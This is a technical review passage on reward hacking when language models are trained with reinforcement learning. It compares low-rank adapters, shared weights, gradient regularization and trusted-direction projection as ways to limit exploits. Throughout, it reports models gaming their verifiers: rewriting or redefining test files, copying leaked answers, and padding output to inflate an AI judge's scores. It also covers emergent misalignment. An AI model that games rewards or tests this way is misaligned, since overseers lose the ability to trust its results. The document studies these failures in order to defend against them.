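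The banana example shows how much a selection rule can concentrate the training signal. Suppose that raters prefer "A banana is indeed yellow" to "A banana is yellow", and that the policy gives the five words of the preferred sentence probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.95, 0.02 and 0.90. ConfPO selects only "indeed", the one word below the average of 0.72, and gives it all of the preferred response's weight, whereas SimPO would give it one fifth. Because the rule selects low-probability words, it tends to select a rare word that earns an undeserved reward.

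An entropy rule may treat the same word differently. Where "indeed" could appear, the policy might give "yellow" a probability of 0.95, "indeed" 0.02 and a third word 0.03. The entropy is 0.23, well below the cutoff of 0.672 in Wang and colleagues' reasoning data, so a mask with that cutoff would skip the word. If "indeed" and "yellow" each reached a probability of 0.5, the entropy would be about 0.69 and the mask would include it. The mask could therefore delay learning of a rare exploit or a rare correct idea, unless training on other tokens raised its probability through shared weights. When answers are short and predictable, the top 20% of tokens would also include positions with much lower entropy, which would weaken this effect. HAPO would cause little delay, since every token keeps at least 90% of its usual signal. Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues measured accuracy and did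 not count exploits, so this difference between the selection rules is still a prediction.

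## Small updates, shared weights and the learning of exploits

A rank-one LoRA update trains less than a thousandth as many parameters as a large model contains, but it may still be able to learn an exploit along with the intended skill. Reinforcement learning supplies little information for the update to store, and a simple exploit may need less capacity than the skill does.

### How much room an exploit needs

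*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much a model can learn from each response. In a policy-gradient step, the gradient of a response's log-probability depends only on the model and the response, so only the advantage carries information about the reward. If the advantage can take $B$ distinguishable values, one response supplies at most $\log_2 B$ bits, or one bit for a pass-or-fail check.

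Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses to each. At one bit per response, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. A rank-one LoRA correction to this model has about 3 million trainable numbers, which is ample capacity for that much information. Rank one reached the same reward as full finetuning on two sets of mathematics problems. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so the comparison was fair. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full finetuning.

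If a rank-one update can store everything a model learns about mathematics from the rewards, it can probably store an exploit too. Specifying one of 1,000 equally likely habits takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. Adding "indeed" to every answer, or redefining the function that runs the tests, is a habit of roughly this kind. Reducing the update's capacity would probably block learning of the mathematics before it blocked such a habit.

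A rare exploit takes time to learn mainly because the model seldom produces it. If one response in 1,000 contains the exploit, a run with 320,000 responses will include about 320 examples even if training never makes it more common. LoRA doesn't change this starting rate, because adding the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior until training begins.

### Ranks that are too low or too high

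Two other studies found that the choice of rank can matter. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems.

| Rank | 1.5-billion-parameter model, six benchmarks (%) | Qwen3-8B, hard problems (%) |
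|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 79.3 |
| 8 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| 16 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| 32 | 42.5 | 77.3 |
| 64 | – | 73.1 |
| 128 | – | 4.7 |
| 256 | – | 2.3 |
| Full finetuning | 44.9 | 77.3 |

The smaller model had scored 40.5% before training, so on average it gained nothing from a rank-one update. But the low rank may not be the cause. Yin and colleagues mostly used DAPO, and when they switched to GRPO, rank 32 also scored only 40.5%. They also used the same learning rate for LoRA and full finetuning, and four of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems.

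A rank-one adapter (the trainable correction that LoRA adds) may be large enough to learn an exploit even if it is too small to learn some mathematical skills. Learning the exploit but not the skills would be the worst outcome of restricting the update.

The collapse at high ranks seems to come from the training settings. Kazakov and Javat kept the learning rate and LoRA's scaling constant fixed and made one pass through the data. With batches of 128 instead of 64, the rank-64 model fell to 8.7%, and a second random seed gave nearly the same result. They report that Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at rank 128 without collapse, so they attribute the failure to the combination of rank, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule.

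A collapsed model could look safe in a test for reward hacking simply because it earns so little reward of any kind. Undertraining creates the same problem, but here it affects the larger update.

### Rank and distance from the starting policy

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*) suggested that LoRA could reduce overoptimization by keeping the policy close to its starting point. They used a rank-8 LoRA update to train a 7-billion-parameter model against a reward model. Judge models preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 47.5% of comparisons when it was trained with a KL penalty, and in 48.2% when it was trained without one. RLHF also made the model's answers less factual, and LoRA largely prevented this. However, Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware for full finetuning, so they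 could not test whether removing the penalty would have harmed a fully finetuned model.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) ran that test on one model with 1 billion parameters in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, a study of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained all three with LoRA on school mathematics for 300 steps at ranks from 4 to 128. In all three, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew with rank and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy hardly depended on rank. Without a KL penalty, Qwen2.5-3B scored 76.0% at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128.

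The smallest model was trained at rank 16 and with full finetuning, each with and without a KL penalty. The KL divergence was about ten times smaller at rank 16 than under full finetuning, and adding the penalty changed it much less. Without the penalty, the reward fell to zero under full finetuning but stayed at almost 4 at rank 16. With the penalty, full finetuning reached a reward of 3.

The rank-16 model therefore earned more reward while moving less, so learning less does not fully explain its low KL. But all runs used the same learning rate, and the best rate for full finetuning is usually about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. The fully finetuned model may therefore have moved too far because its steps were too large. Its breakdown was also a training failure, not reward hacking. Each setting was run with only one random seed.

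Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the KL divergence for a single-layer model. For small updates, it is roughly proportional to

$$\big(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{k}\big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the rank and the weight matrix has $d$ rows and $k$ columns. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, this expression is about 8,930 at rank 4 and 12,800 at rank 128, an increase of 43%. The limit is therefore consistent with a rise in KL but does not explain a tenfold one. The derivation also omits the factor $1/r$ by which developers usually scale a LoRA correction. With that factor, Thinking Machines found almost identical learning curves at all ranks early in training, so the relation between rank and KL may depend on the scaling and the length of the run.

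A smaller KL divergence would probably reduce hacking that appears only far from the starting policy. It would do less against an exploit the model already uses fairly often, because such an exploit can become dominant with little increase in KL divergence.

### Rank-one adapters and broad misbehaviour

Research on emergent misalignment provides direct evidence that a very small update can hold undesirable behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on narrowly harmful examples starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues produced this effect in 2025 with a single rank-one adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a later version of their setup, in which the frozen model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the training data contain risky financial advice.

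A low-rank update can still be large. In that setup, the scaling constant is 256 for the rank-one adapter, compared with 64 for a rank-32 alternative, so the single direction can have a strong effect. The result is consistent with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that a rank-one update was enough to teach refusal in safety training.

However, Turner and colleagues also used supervised training, on harmful answers written in advance. As with refusal, the experiment shows that a rank-one update has enough capacity for the behaviour, but not that reinforcement learning would find an exploit at that rank.

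Another supervised experiment suggests that a low rank can make such behaviour more likely. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. After training with a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of the responses were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full finetuning on the same data.

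Their explanation is that adopting a generally harmful character is a shortcut that makes the flawed code easier to predict. A model with enough capacity can learn the narrow habit of writing flawed code directly, so it relies less on the shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly suggested that models rely more on simple features when capacity is limited.

The difference does not hold for all data. When Drake and Eberstadt used openly harmful medical advice, full finetuning also made the model misbehave broadly, in roughly a fifth of its responses. Most of their comparisons use one family of models, but their results are a counterexample to the idea that a smaller update is always safer.

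### The missing comparison of hack rates

The most useful experiment would be to train the same model with LoRA and with full finetuning in an environment with a known loophole, then compare hack rates at equal proxy reward. Searches have found no published experiment of this kind.

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues fully finetuned the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and used LoRA for those with 7 or 8 billion, so any difference between the methods could come from model size. The results still show that LoRA doesn't prevent reward hacking, since Qwen2.5-7B learned to rewrite the test file when trained with a rank-128 adapter.

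*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares full finetuning with LoRA at a fixed compute budget, using AI judges to supply the reward. On a 1,000-question test, full finetuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with three versions of the reward, while a rank-32 LoRA adapter scored 0.295 with each. Full finetuning also produced responses that were two to four times as long on average. LoRA may therefore have exploited a judge's preference for length less, particularly with the first reward, where the scores were nearly equal. But an AI judge also graded the test, and LoRA learned less with the other two rewards. It is also impossible to tell from length alone how much of the extra text was padding.

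### A verifier with planted mistakes

Whether a model learns an exploit depends on more than the size of the update. LoRA and full finetuning both use the same weights for every prompt, so what the model learns on one problem can affect its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a system small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

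The task is to multiply two whole numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. The model answers with two digits, so there are 100 possible answers. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied the share of prompts that had the same designated wrong answer, from each prompt having its own to all 64 having the same one. The verifier made exactly 64 mistakes in every condition, so the error count could not distinguish the conditions.

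They first trained a two-layer network with 101,706 parameters by supervised learning, using training targets that included a small share of the designated wrong answers. The network then gave the correct answer 44.1% of the time. They measured hacking by the hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over the prompts. The hack fraction was 0.128 before reinforcement learning.

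In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should leave the hack fraction unchanged, because the exact optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Any change therefore comes from how training approaches the optimum, or from stopping before it gets there.

### Why rejection on one prompt affects all the others

Suppose the model sometimes answers 77, and the verifier accepts 77 on some prompts and rejects it on the rest. Let the pass rate $V$ be the probability that an answer passes, and assume it is the same on every prompt. Training compares each answer's reward with $V$.

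The answer 77 earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, so its advantage is $1-V$ or $-V$. Training therefore makes 77 more probable after an acceptance and less probable after a rejection, and both updates change the same weights. If the network produces 77 in a similar way on different prompts, a rejection on one prompt lowers its probability on all of them, including those where the verifier would accept it.

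In the simplest case, the model gives 77 the same probability on every prompt, and an update on any prompt has the same effect on all the others. If the verifier accepts 77 on a share $u$ of the prompts, the net push is proportional to

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

So the other prompts push an exploit up when its acceptance share is above the pass rate, and down when it is below.

At a pass rate of 0.5, an answer with an acceptance share of 0.1 gets a push of $0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.4$. With a share of 0.9, the push is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = +0.4$. The pass rate usually rises during training, so the push on an exploit can turn from positive to negative unless the exploit works on every prompt. At a pass rate of 0.95, for example, the answer with a share of 0.9 gets a push of −0.05.

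Training on other prompts reinforces a correct answer much less, because most multiplication problems have different answers. A wrong answer that is rewarded on every problem therefore has an advantage over the correct ones.

The formula is a simplification, because prompts in a real network do not all count equally. A prompt matters more if the model often gives the wrong answer on it, or if an update on it strongly affects the model's answers on other prompts. Li and colleagues replace $u$ with a share weighted by both factors. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, the starting network gave that answer a probability of about 0.033 on the prompt where it was accepted and 0.005 on each of the others. That prompt, one of 64, accounted for about 9% of the answer's total probability across all prompts.

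They compared these predictions with the exact effect that prompts had on one another during training. The weighted version predicted the right direction at 93% of the points when they averaged over prompts, and for 70% of individual prompts. The simple version was right for 71% of the averages and 53% of individual prompts, the latter being about as good as guessing. The threshold is therefore useful for understanding the mechanism but not for predicting what will happen to a particular exploit.

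### Rare and common exploits

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained the network for 400 steps with ten random seeds. They chose the smallest learning rate that gave a proxy reward within 0.001 of the best.

| | Hack fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| Wrong answer accepted on one prompt | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| Wrong answer accepted on all prompts | 0.160 | 0.840 |

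Training nearly eliminated the rare exploits, even though each earned full reward on its own prompt. The common exploit survived, but its final hack fraction ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across the ten seeds, with a median of 0.11. Without the seed that reached 0.56, the mean would also have been about 0.11, below the starting value. At this learning rate, training suppressed the rare exploits far more than the common one, but the experiment is weak evidence that training amplified the common one.

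The outcome also depended strongly on the learning rate. The next table shows the average change in the hack fraction from its starting value.

| Learning rate | Accepted on one prompt | Accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

At a learning rate of 0.003, the common exploit grew and the rare ones still shrank in all ten seeds. At 0.01, both kinds grew. The difference between rare and common exploits had the same sign at every learning rate where training did not diverge, but whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate. The pattern was similar with GRPO, where rare exploits changed by −0.103 and the common one by +0.663.

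In these runs, the starting network had learned each wrong answer mainly on the prompts where the verifier would accept it. To separate where an answer was learned from where it was accepted, Li and colleagues also trained starting networks that gave one wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, and varied only the prompts on which the verifier accepted it. Even when the verifier accepted that answer on half of the prompts, the network suppressed it more than a control policy with separate parameters for each prompt did. This fits the threshold, because the pass rate soon rises above one half.

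Without a KL penalty, training suppressed wrong answers that passed on only one prompt. A strong penalty removed this suppression because it kept the policy close to its starting mixture of right and wrong answers. The hack fraction returned to its starting value, and accuracy was 0.821 instead of 0.978. A restriction that works by limiting KL could have the same effect.

Which mistakes developers fix in a verifier may also matter more than how many they fix. Li and colleagues gave a verifier 64 rare mistakes, one on each prompt, and one common mistake that applied to all 64 prompts. Fixing either kind removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. But fixing the common mistake led to accuracy 8 points higher than fixing the rare ones, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate of 0.003.

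### Separate weights for each prompt

If shared weights cause the difference between rare and common exploits, separate weights should remove it. Li and colleagues tested this by giving each prompt its own copy of the starting network and training each copy only on that prompt. The hack fraction then hardly depended on how many prompts had the same wrong answer. With the common exploit, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 0.959.

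For rare exploits, the hack fraction was close to its minimum with either design, so Li and colleagues compared the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one. Averaged on a log scale, separate copies raised these odds by a factor of about 2.7 for rare exploits and lowered them by a factor of about 8 for the common exploit. Separation therefore removed an effect that had suppressed rare exploits as well as one that had favoured the common exploit.

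The copies still suppressed most wrong answers because the correct answer was initially more likely on most prompts. When two answers earn the same reward, a basic policy-gradient step increases the probability of the more likely one faster. This effect does not depend on other prompts.

LoRA and fixed weight masks do not separate prompts in this way, because the trained weights still affect almost every input. Thinking Machines cites earlier research finding that, when LoRA covers all layers, a small step on one example affects other examples in about the same way as in full finetuning. If so, LoRA should leave both forces roughly unchanged. Sparse memory finetuning separates prompts more, since each trained value affects only the inputs for which the model reads its slot.

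Suppose a few problems in a programming course have weak tests that a particular wrong program can pass. With shared weights, the program's failures on all the other problems help to suppress it. If each group of problems trained its own weights, those failures would no longer suppress it in the group with the weak tests. By contrast, an exploit that redefines the test function works on every problem, so with separate weights the model would have to learn it again for each group.

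This is still a prediction for language models. In the multiplication task, the exploit is one fixed two-digit answer, which the network had already seen in supervised training. A language model can express one exploit in many different ways, and has to discover some exploits during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that their mechanism may explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking and others do not, but they have not measured it in those systems. Until someone does, developers who separate weights should count exploits that work on only a few problems as well as those that work on all of them.

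## Restricting the direction of updates

Results with rank-one adapters suggest that a very small update can encode an exploit, so the direction of an update may matter more than its size. Two methods from 2026 steer training without selecting particular weights to train. Gradient regularization discourages the policy from settling where the proxy reward changes steeply. Trusted-direction gradient alignment restricts changes in each layer's output to directions that clean examples have shown to be useful.

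### Why a steep reward may be a wrong one

A KL penalty protects the proxy's accuracy by limiting how far the policy can move. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, would rather let the policy move anywhere the proxy is accurate. Ideally, the objective would subtract the reward model's error on the policy's current responses. Measuring that error would take new human comparisons throughout training, so they subtract the squared length of the gradient instead:

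$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their argument for this substitution has three steps.

First, the penalty favours flat maxima. If the gradient is small throughout a region, the reward differs little between nearby settings of the weights. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat, but training on random batches keeps pushing the weights off the top, where the gradient is larger on a sharp peak than on a flat one.

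The second step goes from weights to responses. A small change in the weights changes the responses slightly, so at a flat maximum the proxy reward should also stay nearly the same when the responses change slightly. If the proxy reward is smooth enough, the policy will rarely produce two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.

In the third step, Ackermann and colleagues assume that similar responses deserve similar scores. Whenever the proxy scores two similar responses very differently, it must then be wrong about the difference. Let $\delta$ be the greatest distance at which two responses count as similar, and $L$ the fastest rate at which true reward can change with distance. Let $P$ be the share of sampled pairs that are similar but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward, with $K > L\delta$. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at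 least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P.$$

For example, if similar responses can differ by at most 0.2 in true reward but a tenth of the pairs differ by more than 2 in proxy reward, the excess loss is at least $2(0.88 - 0.55)^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.022$. (Guessing at random gives a total loss of about 0.69.)

This inequality shows that steep regions contain errors, but it does not rule out errors in flat ones. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the proxy has a flat maximum in the wrong place, their method could even cause reward hacking, and the small gradient would wrongly suggest that the proxy is accurate there. They did not see this in their experiments.

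They also point out that the theory assumes continuous actions drawn from a Gaussian distribution, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. Applying the theory to text requires some measure of distance between responses, perhaps based on meaning. Even then, true reward may not vary smoothly, since changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong.

### The update and its relation to sharpness-aware minimization

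Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients of the loss $\mathcal{L} = -J$:

$$g_1 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad g_2 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta + \varepsilon g_1), \qquad g = g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The trial step from $\theta$ to $\theta + \varepsilon g_1$ moves towards lower reward. The optimizer then returns to $\theta$ and uses $g$ in place of $g_1$.

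For a single weight with $g_1 = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, if the reward is accelerating, the slope just behind is gentler, say 0.998, and $g = 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.8$. If the reward is levelling off, the slope just behind is steeper, say 1.002, and $g = 1.2$. The method therefore takes smaller steps when the proxy reward starts to rise more steeply. In one of the experiments without regularization, the gradient norm grew just as reward hacking began.

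The extra gradient adds little time because both gradients use the same responses. In a mathematics experiment, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the extra gradient lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an older way to find flat optima. It minimizes the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon).$$

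In practice, SAM moves a distance $\rho$ up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. When $\gamma = \varepsilon = \rho/\|g_1\|$, $g$ equals $g_2$ and the formula gives the same update, so SAM is a special case of gradient regularization.

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) added periodic SAM steps to GRPO. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, random changes to the final weights raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.44 after ordinary GRPO, so SAM found a flatter region. The share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed. The researchers attribute the rise to the most common correct solutions gaining probability more slowly, which leaves more for rare ones.

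Their experiments did not include a loophole. In their derivation, a "correct" response is any response the verifier accepts, including a successful hack. SAM could therefore preserve whichever is rarer, honest solutions or hacks.

### Results against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues compared gradient regularization with a KL penalty for three kinds of proxy. When the proxy was a reward model, they trained on general instructions and measured how often GPT-4.1 nano chose the policy's answers over reference answers. When it was rules or an AI judge, they trained on school mathematics and measured accuracy.

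| Proxy reward | Policy size (billion parameters) | No regularization (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient regularization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rules | 0.5 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules | 1.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge | 0.5 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge | 1.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

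Reward hacking was clearest with the AI judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the smaller policy learned to inflate its scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The scores kept rising after true accuracy had peaked. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage, although both policies were still less accurate than with rule-based rewards.

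The rules gave points for formatting as well as for correct answers. The smaller policy optimized mainly for the formatting points when trained without regularization. With gradient regularization, it solved more problems and earned slightly fewer formatting points.

Ackermann and colleagues also describe a preference for easy questions as reward hacking, but it is better described as uneven learning, since solving easy problems is part of the intended task. In a harder set of mathematics problems, they measured accuracy on question types that the model had originally answered correctly less than 20% of the time. Without regularization, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularization, it reached 16.2%.

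The comparison with the KL penalty is fairest for reward models, where Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of both methods. In the mathematics experiments, they did not tune the KL penalty, and they gave gradient regularization a higher learning rate. With reward models, gradient regularization's win rate was 1.6 points higher than the KL penalty's for the two smaller policies and 6.4 points higher for the largest. But GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training preferences and judged the final outputs, so these win rates would not reveal a policy that exploited its biases. They also stopped each of these runs early based on its win rate during training, so the results can't show whether hacking would have come later.

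More direct evidence for the mechanism comes from a summarization experiment in which a larger "gold" reward model supplied the true preferences. Stronger gradient regularization lowered the proxy's error on the policy's own responses, in some cases below its level before training. A KL penalty did not do this. Gradient regularization had therefore moved the policy to a region where the proxy was more accurate, as the theory predicts.

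### A loophole that works on every problem

Neither gradient regularization nor SAM prevented hacking in an environment with a more reliable exploit. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built this environment from a large set of math problems. They put the correct answer at the start of each prompt, disguised as a problem number, so a question whose answer is 24 begins with "24." The verifier checks only the final answer, which means a model can earn full reward by copying the number and writing plausible working around it.

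To identify hacks, the researchers replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model still answered correctly. KL divergence from the starting policy rose about as much in a model trained with the loophole as in one trained without it, so it did not indicate hacking.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, computed the gradient that would make each response more probable. In this environment, the gradient's length also did not clearly distinguish individual hacks from honest solutions. When they discarded the length and grouped responses by direction, they could separate the two kinds fairly well, given labels for 16 examples from each group.

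Copying the number could be the kind of flat but wrong maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warn about, because it works on every training problem and a small change in the weights would probably not stop it. Nobody has measured how flat the reward is around this exploit, so this explanation of why the two methods failed is a guess.

### Directional drift in hacking runs

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* proposes to control direction instead. The idea builds on Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They took the total weight change from reinforcement learning in each matrix and used singular value decomposition to split it into components $\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$, the form in which SyCo writes LoRA adapters, ordered from the largest $\sigma_i$ to the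 smallest. Each component responds to one pattern in the layer's input, $v_i$, by shifting its output in one direction, $u_i$. Cai and colleagues kept only the first component, enlarged it to the size of the full update and added it to the original model. On average, this preserved about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. The leading direction also changed in a nearly linear way during training. (An update can still have nearly full rank, as Mukherjee and colleagues found, if the other components are numerous but matter little.)

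If honest learning follows a steady direction, a turn away from it might be a sign of hacking. The researchers therefore compared the leading output direction at step 20 with the one at step 80. In a run without the loophole, the cosine similarity between the two averaged about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) in nearly every type of weight matrix. In a hacking run, it averaged about 0.6 (53 degrees) and fell below 0.1 in some layers.

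This drift may not cause hacking. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model found the loophole within about 50 steps, so between steps 20 and 80 it switched from solving problems to copying numbers. A switch between two tasks that involve no hacking might turn the leading direction just as much. Comparing the hacking run with a run that switches from, say, algebra to geometry would test whether the drift is specific to hacking.

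### Projection onto trusted directions

Trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA) begins with a short supervised run on clean data. A singular value decomposition of the resulting weight change gives the $K$ leading output directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, TDGA replaces each gradient matrix $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^\top G, \qquad \Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^K \sigma_j}.$$

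Sun and colleagues' projection for safety training removes a few directions to protect general abilities, whereas TDGA removes all but a few.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose the clean run changed its weights by

$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -0.6 \\ 3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are perpendicular, since $4(-0.6) + 3(0.8) = 0$, so their lengths, 5 and 1, are the singular values. The leading output direction is the first column divided by its length, $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. With rank 1, $\alpha_1 = 1$. If reinforcement learning then produces the gradient

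$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the first step is $u^\top G = (0.8 + 1.2,\; 1.6 - 0.6) = (2, 1)$. Multiplying by $u$ gives

$$G^{\parallel} = u\,(2, 1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns are now multiples of $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the update can change the layer's two outputs only in the ratio 4 to 3.

However, the projection does not restrict which inputs the layer can learn to use. The leading component of the clean run responded only to the first input, but the projected gradient also uses the second. If the second input carried the leaked answer, the layer could still learn to react to it. Under plain gradient descent, rank-1 TDGA is equivalent to a rank-one LoRA correction with $B$ fixed at $u$ and only $A$ trained. It blocks an exploit only if the exploit needs an output direction that the clean run did not use much.

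At higher ranks, the factors $\alpha_i$ also shrink the gradient. With both directions in the example, an ordinary projection would leave $G$ unchanged, but TDGA multiplies the part along the first direction by 5/6 and the part along the second by 1/6. As with other projections, Adam's rescaling could undo some of this shrinkage and move the update out of the trusted directions.

### True reward with and without projection

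The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 24,379 problems with the leaked answers. The researchers measured true reward on 1,498 other problems with the loophole removed.

| Method | True reward after two passes through the data | After one pass | Highest at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.509 |
| SAM | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.525 |
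| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.510 | 0.532 | 0.541 |

After two passes, the three methods without projection had lost all their true reward, while TDGA kept 0.51 to 0.53. Gradient regularization and SAM slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. The paper doesn't report how strong either one was, so they might have done better with other settings.

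Most of TDGA's advantage comes from avoiding this collapse. Its highest true reward, 0.541, is only 0.036 above the peak of ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,498 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 0.013, and the maximum of a noisy curve tends to overestimate the true peak.

The table also stops at a point in training that favours the restricted versions. The reported batch settings imply 2,048 responses per step, or eight responses to each of 256 problems, so one pass through the data takes about 95 steps and two passes about 190. The versions with ranks 5 and 10 stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. The rank 1 version had not reached the hacking regime after 400 steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached it in about 50. The researchers call their study preliminary.

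### Clean data, trusted directions or slower learning

TDGA uses information that the other methods lack. The verifier gives the same reward for a copied answer as for a solved problem, but the clean examples contain no leaked answers to copy, so they provide information about the intended task that the proxy reward does not. Ward and colleagues also use outside information, but theirs comes from a monitor that flags bad responses.

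It is unclear whether the trusted directions are a good way to use this information. Cai and colleagues found that supervised finetuning, unlike reinforcement learning, did not concentrate its improvements in one leading component, but TDGA takes its directions from a supervised run. The drift measurements compare two stages of the same reinforcement learning run, so they don't show that the supervised directions match those of honest reinforcement learning.

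Using the same clean data in another way might work equally well, so a useful baseline would give the model the same supervised steps and then train it with ordinary reinforcement learning. A small amount of outside information can help even without a projection. In the same environment, Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped training early, used their labelled gradient groups to filter out likely hacks, and finetuned the model on the remaining responses. True accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose responses at random and 5.7% when they let reinforcement learning continue. A model trained without the loophole reached 48.4%.

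The study has no control with random directions of the same rank, which would show whether the choice of directions matters. Reinforcement learning can improve mathematical performance within a very small, partly random set of directions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fixed random matrices to combine the leading directions of a model's original weights, and trained only the amount of each combination. Training 504 numbers this way raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average score on six mathematics tests from 32.7% to 46.1%, compared with 48.0% for full finetuning. TDGA's high true reward is therefore weak evidence that its particular directions were necessary.

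Random directions might also delay hacking just by slowing training, which could produce much of the pattern in the table. In a matrix with 2,048 rows, projecting a random gradient onto one output direction leaves only about 2% of its length. All methods in the TDGA experiment used the same learning rate, so the projected runs may have taken much smaller steps. A run without projection that learned at an eighth of the speed would reach the hacking regime at about step 400 instead of step 50. At step 190, it would be roughly where the full-speed run was at step 24, and its true reward might still be near 0.5.

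### Reduction or delay

Ranks 5 and 10 only delayed hacking, because both runs eventually started to hack. Rank 1 may have either delayed or reduced it. Its 400 steps are eight times as many as ordinary training took to produce hacking, but hacking often starts late in this environment when something makes it harder to learn. Wang, Joshi and colleagues showed this by disguising the leaked answer as a calculation, such as "3x3+3" for 12. The model took longer to exploit calculations with more steps, but every version ended with a proxy reward close to 1.

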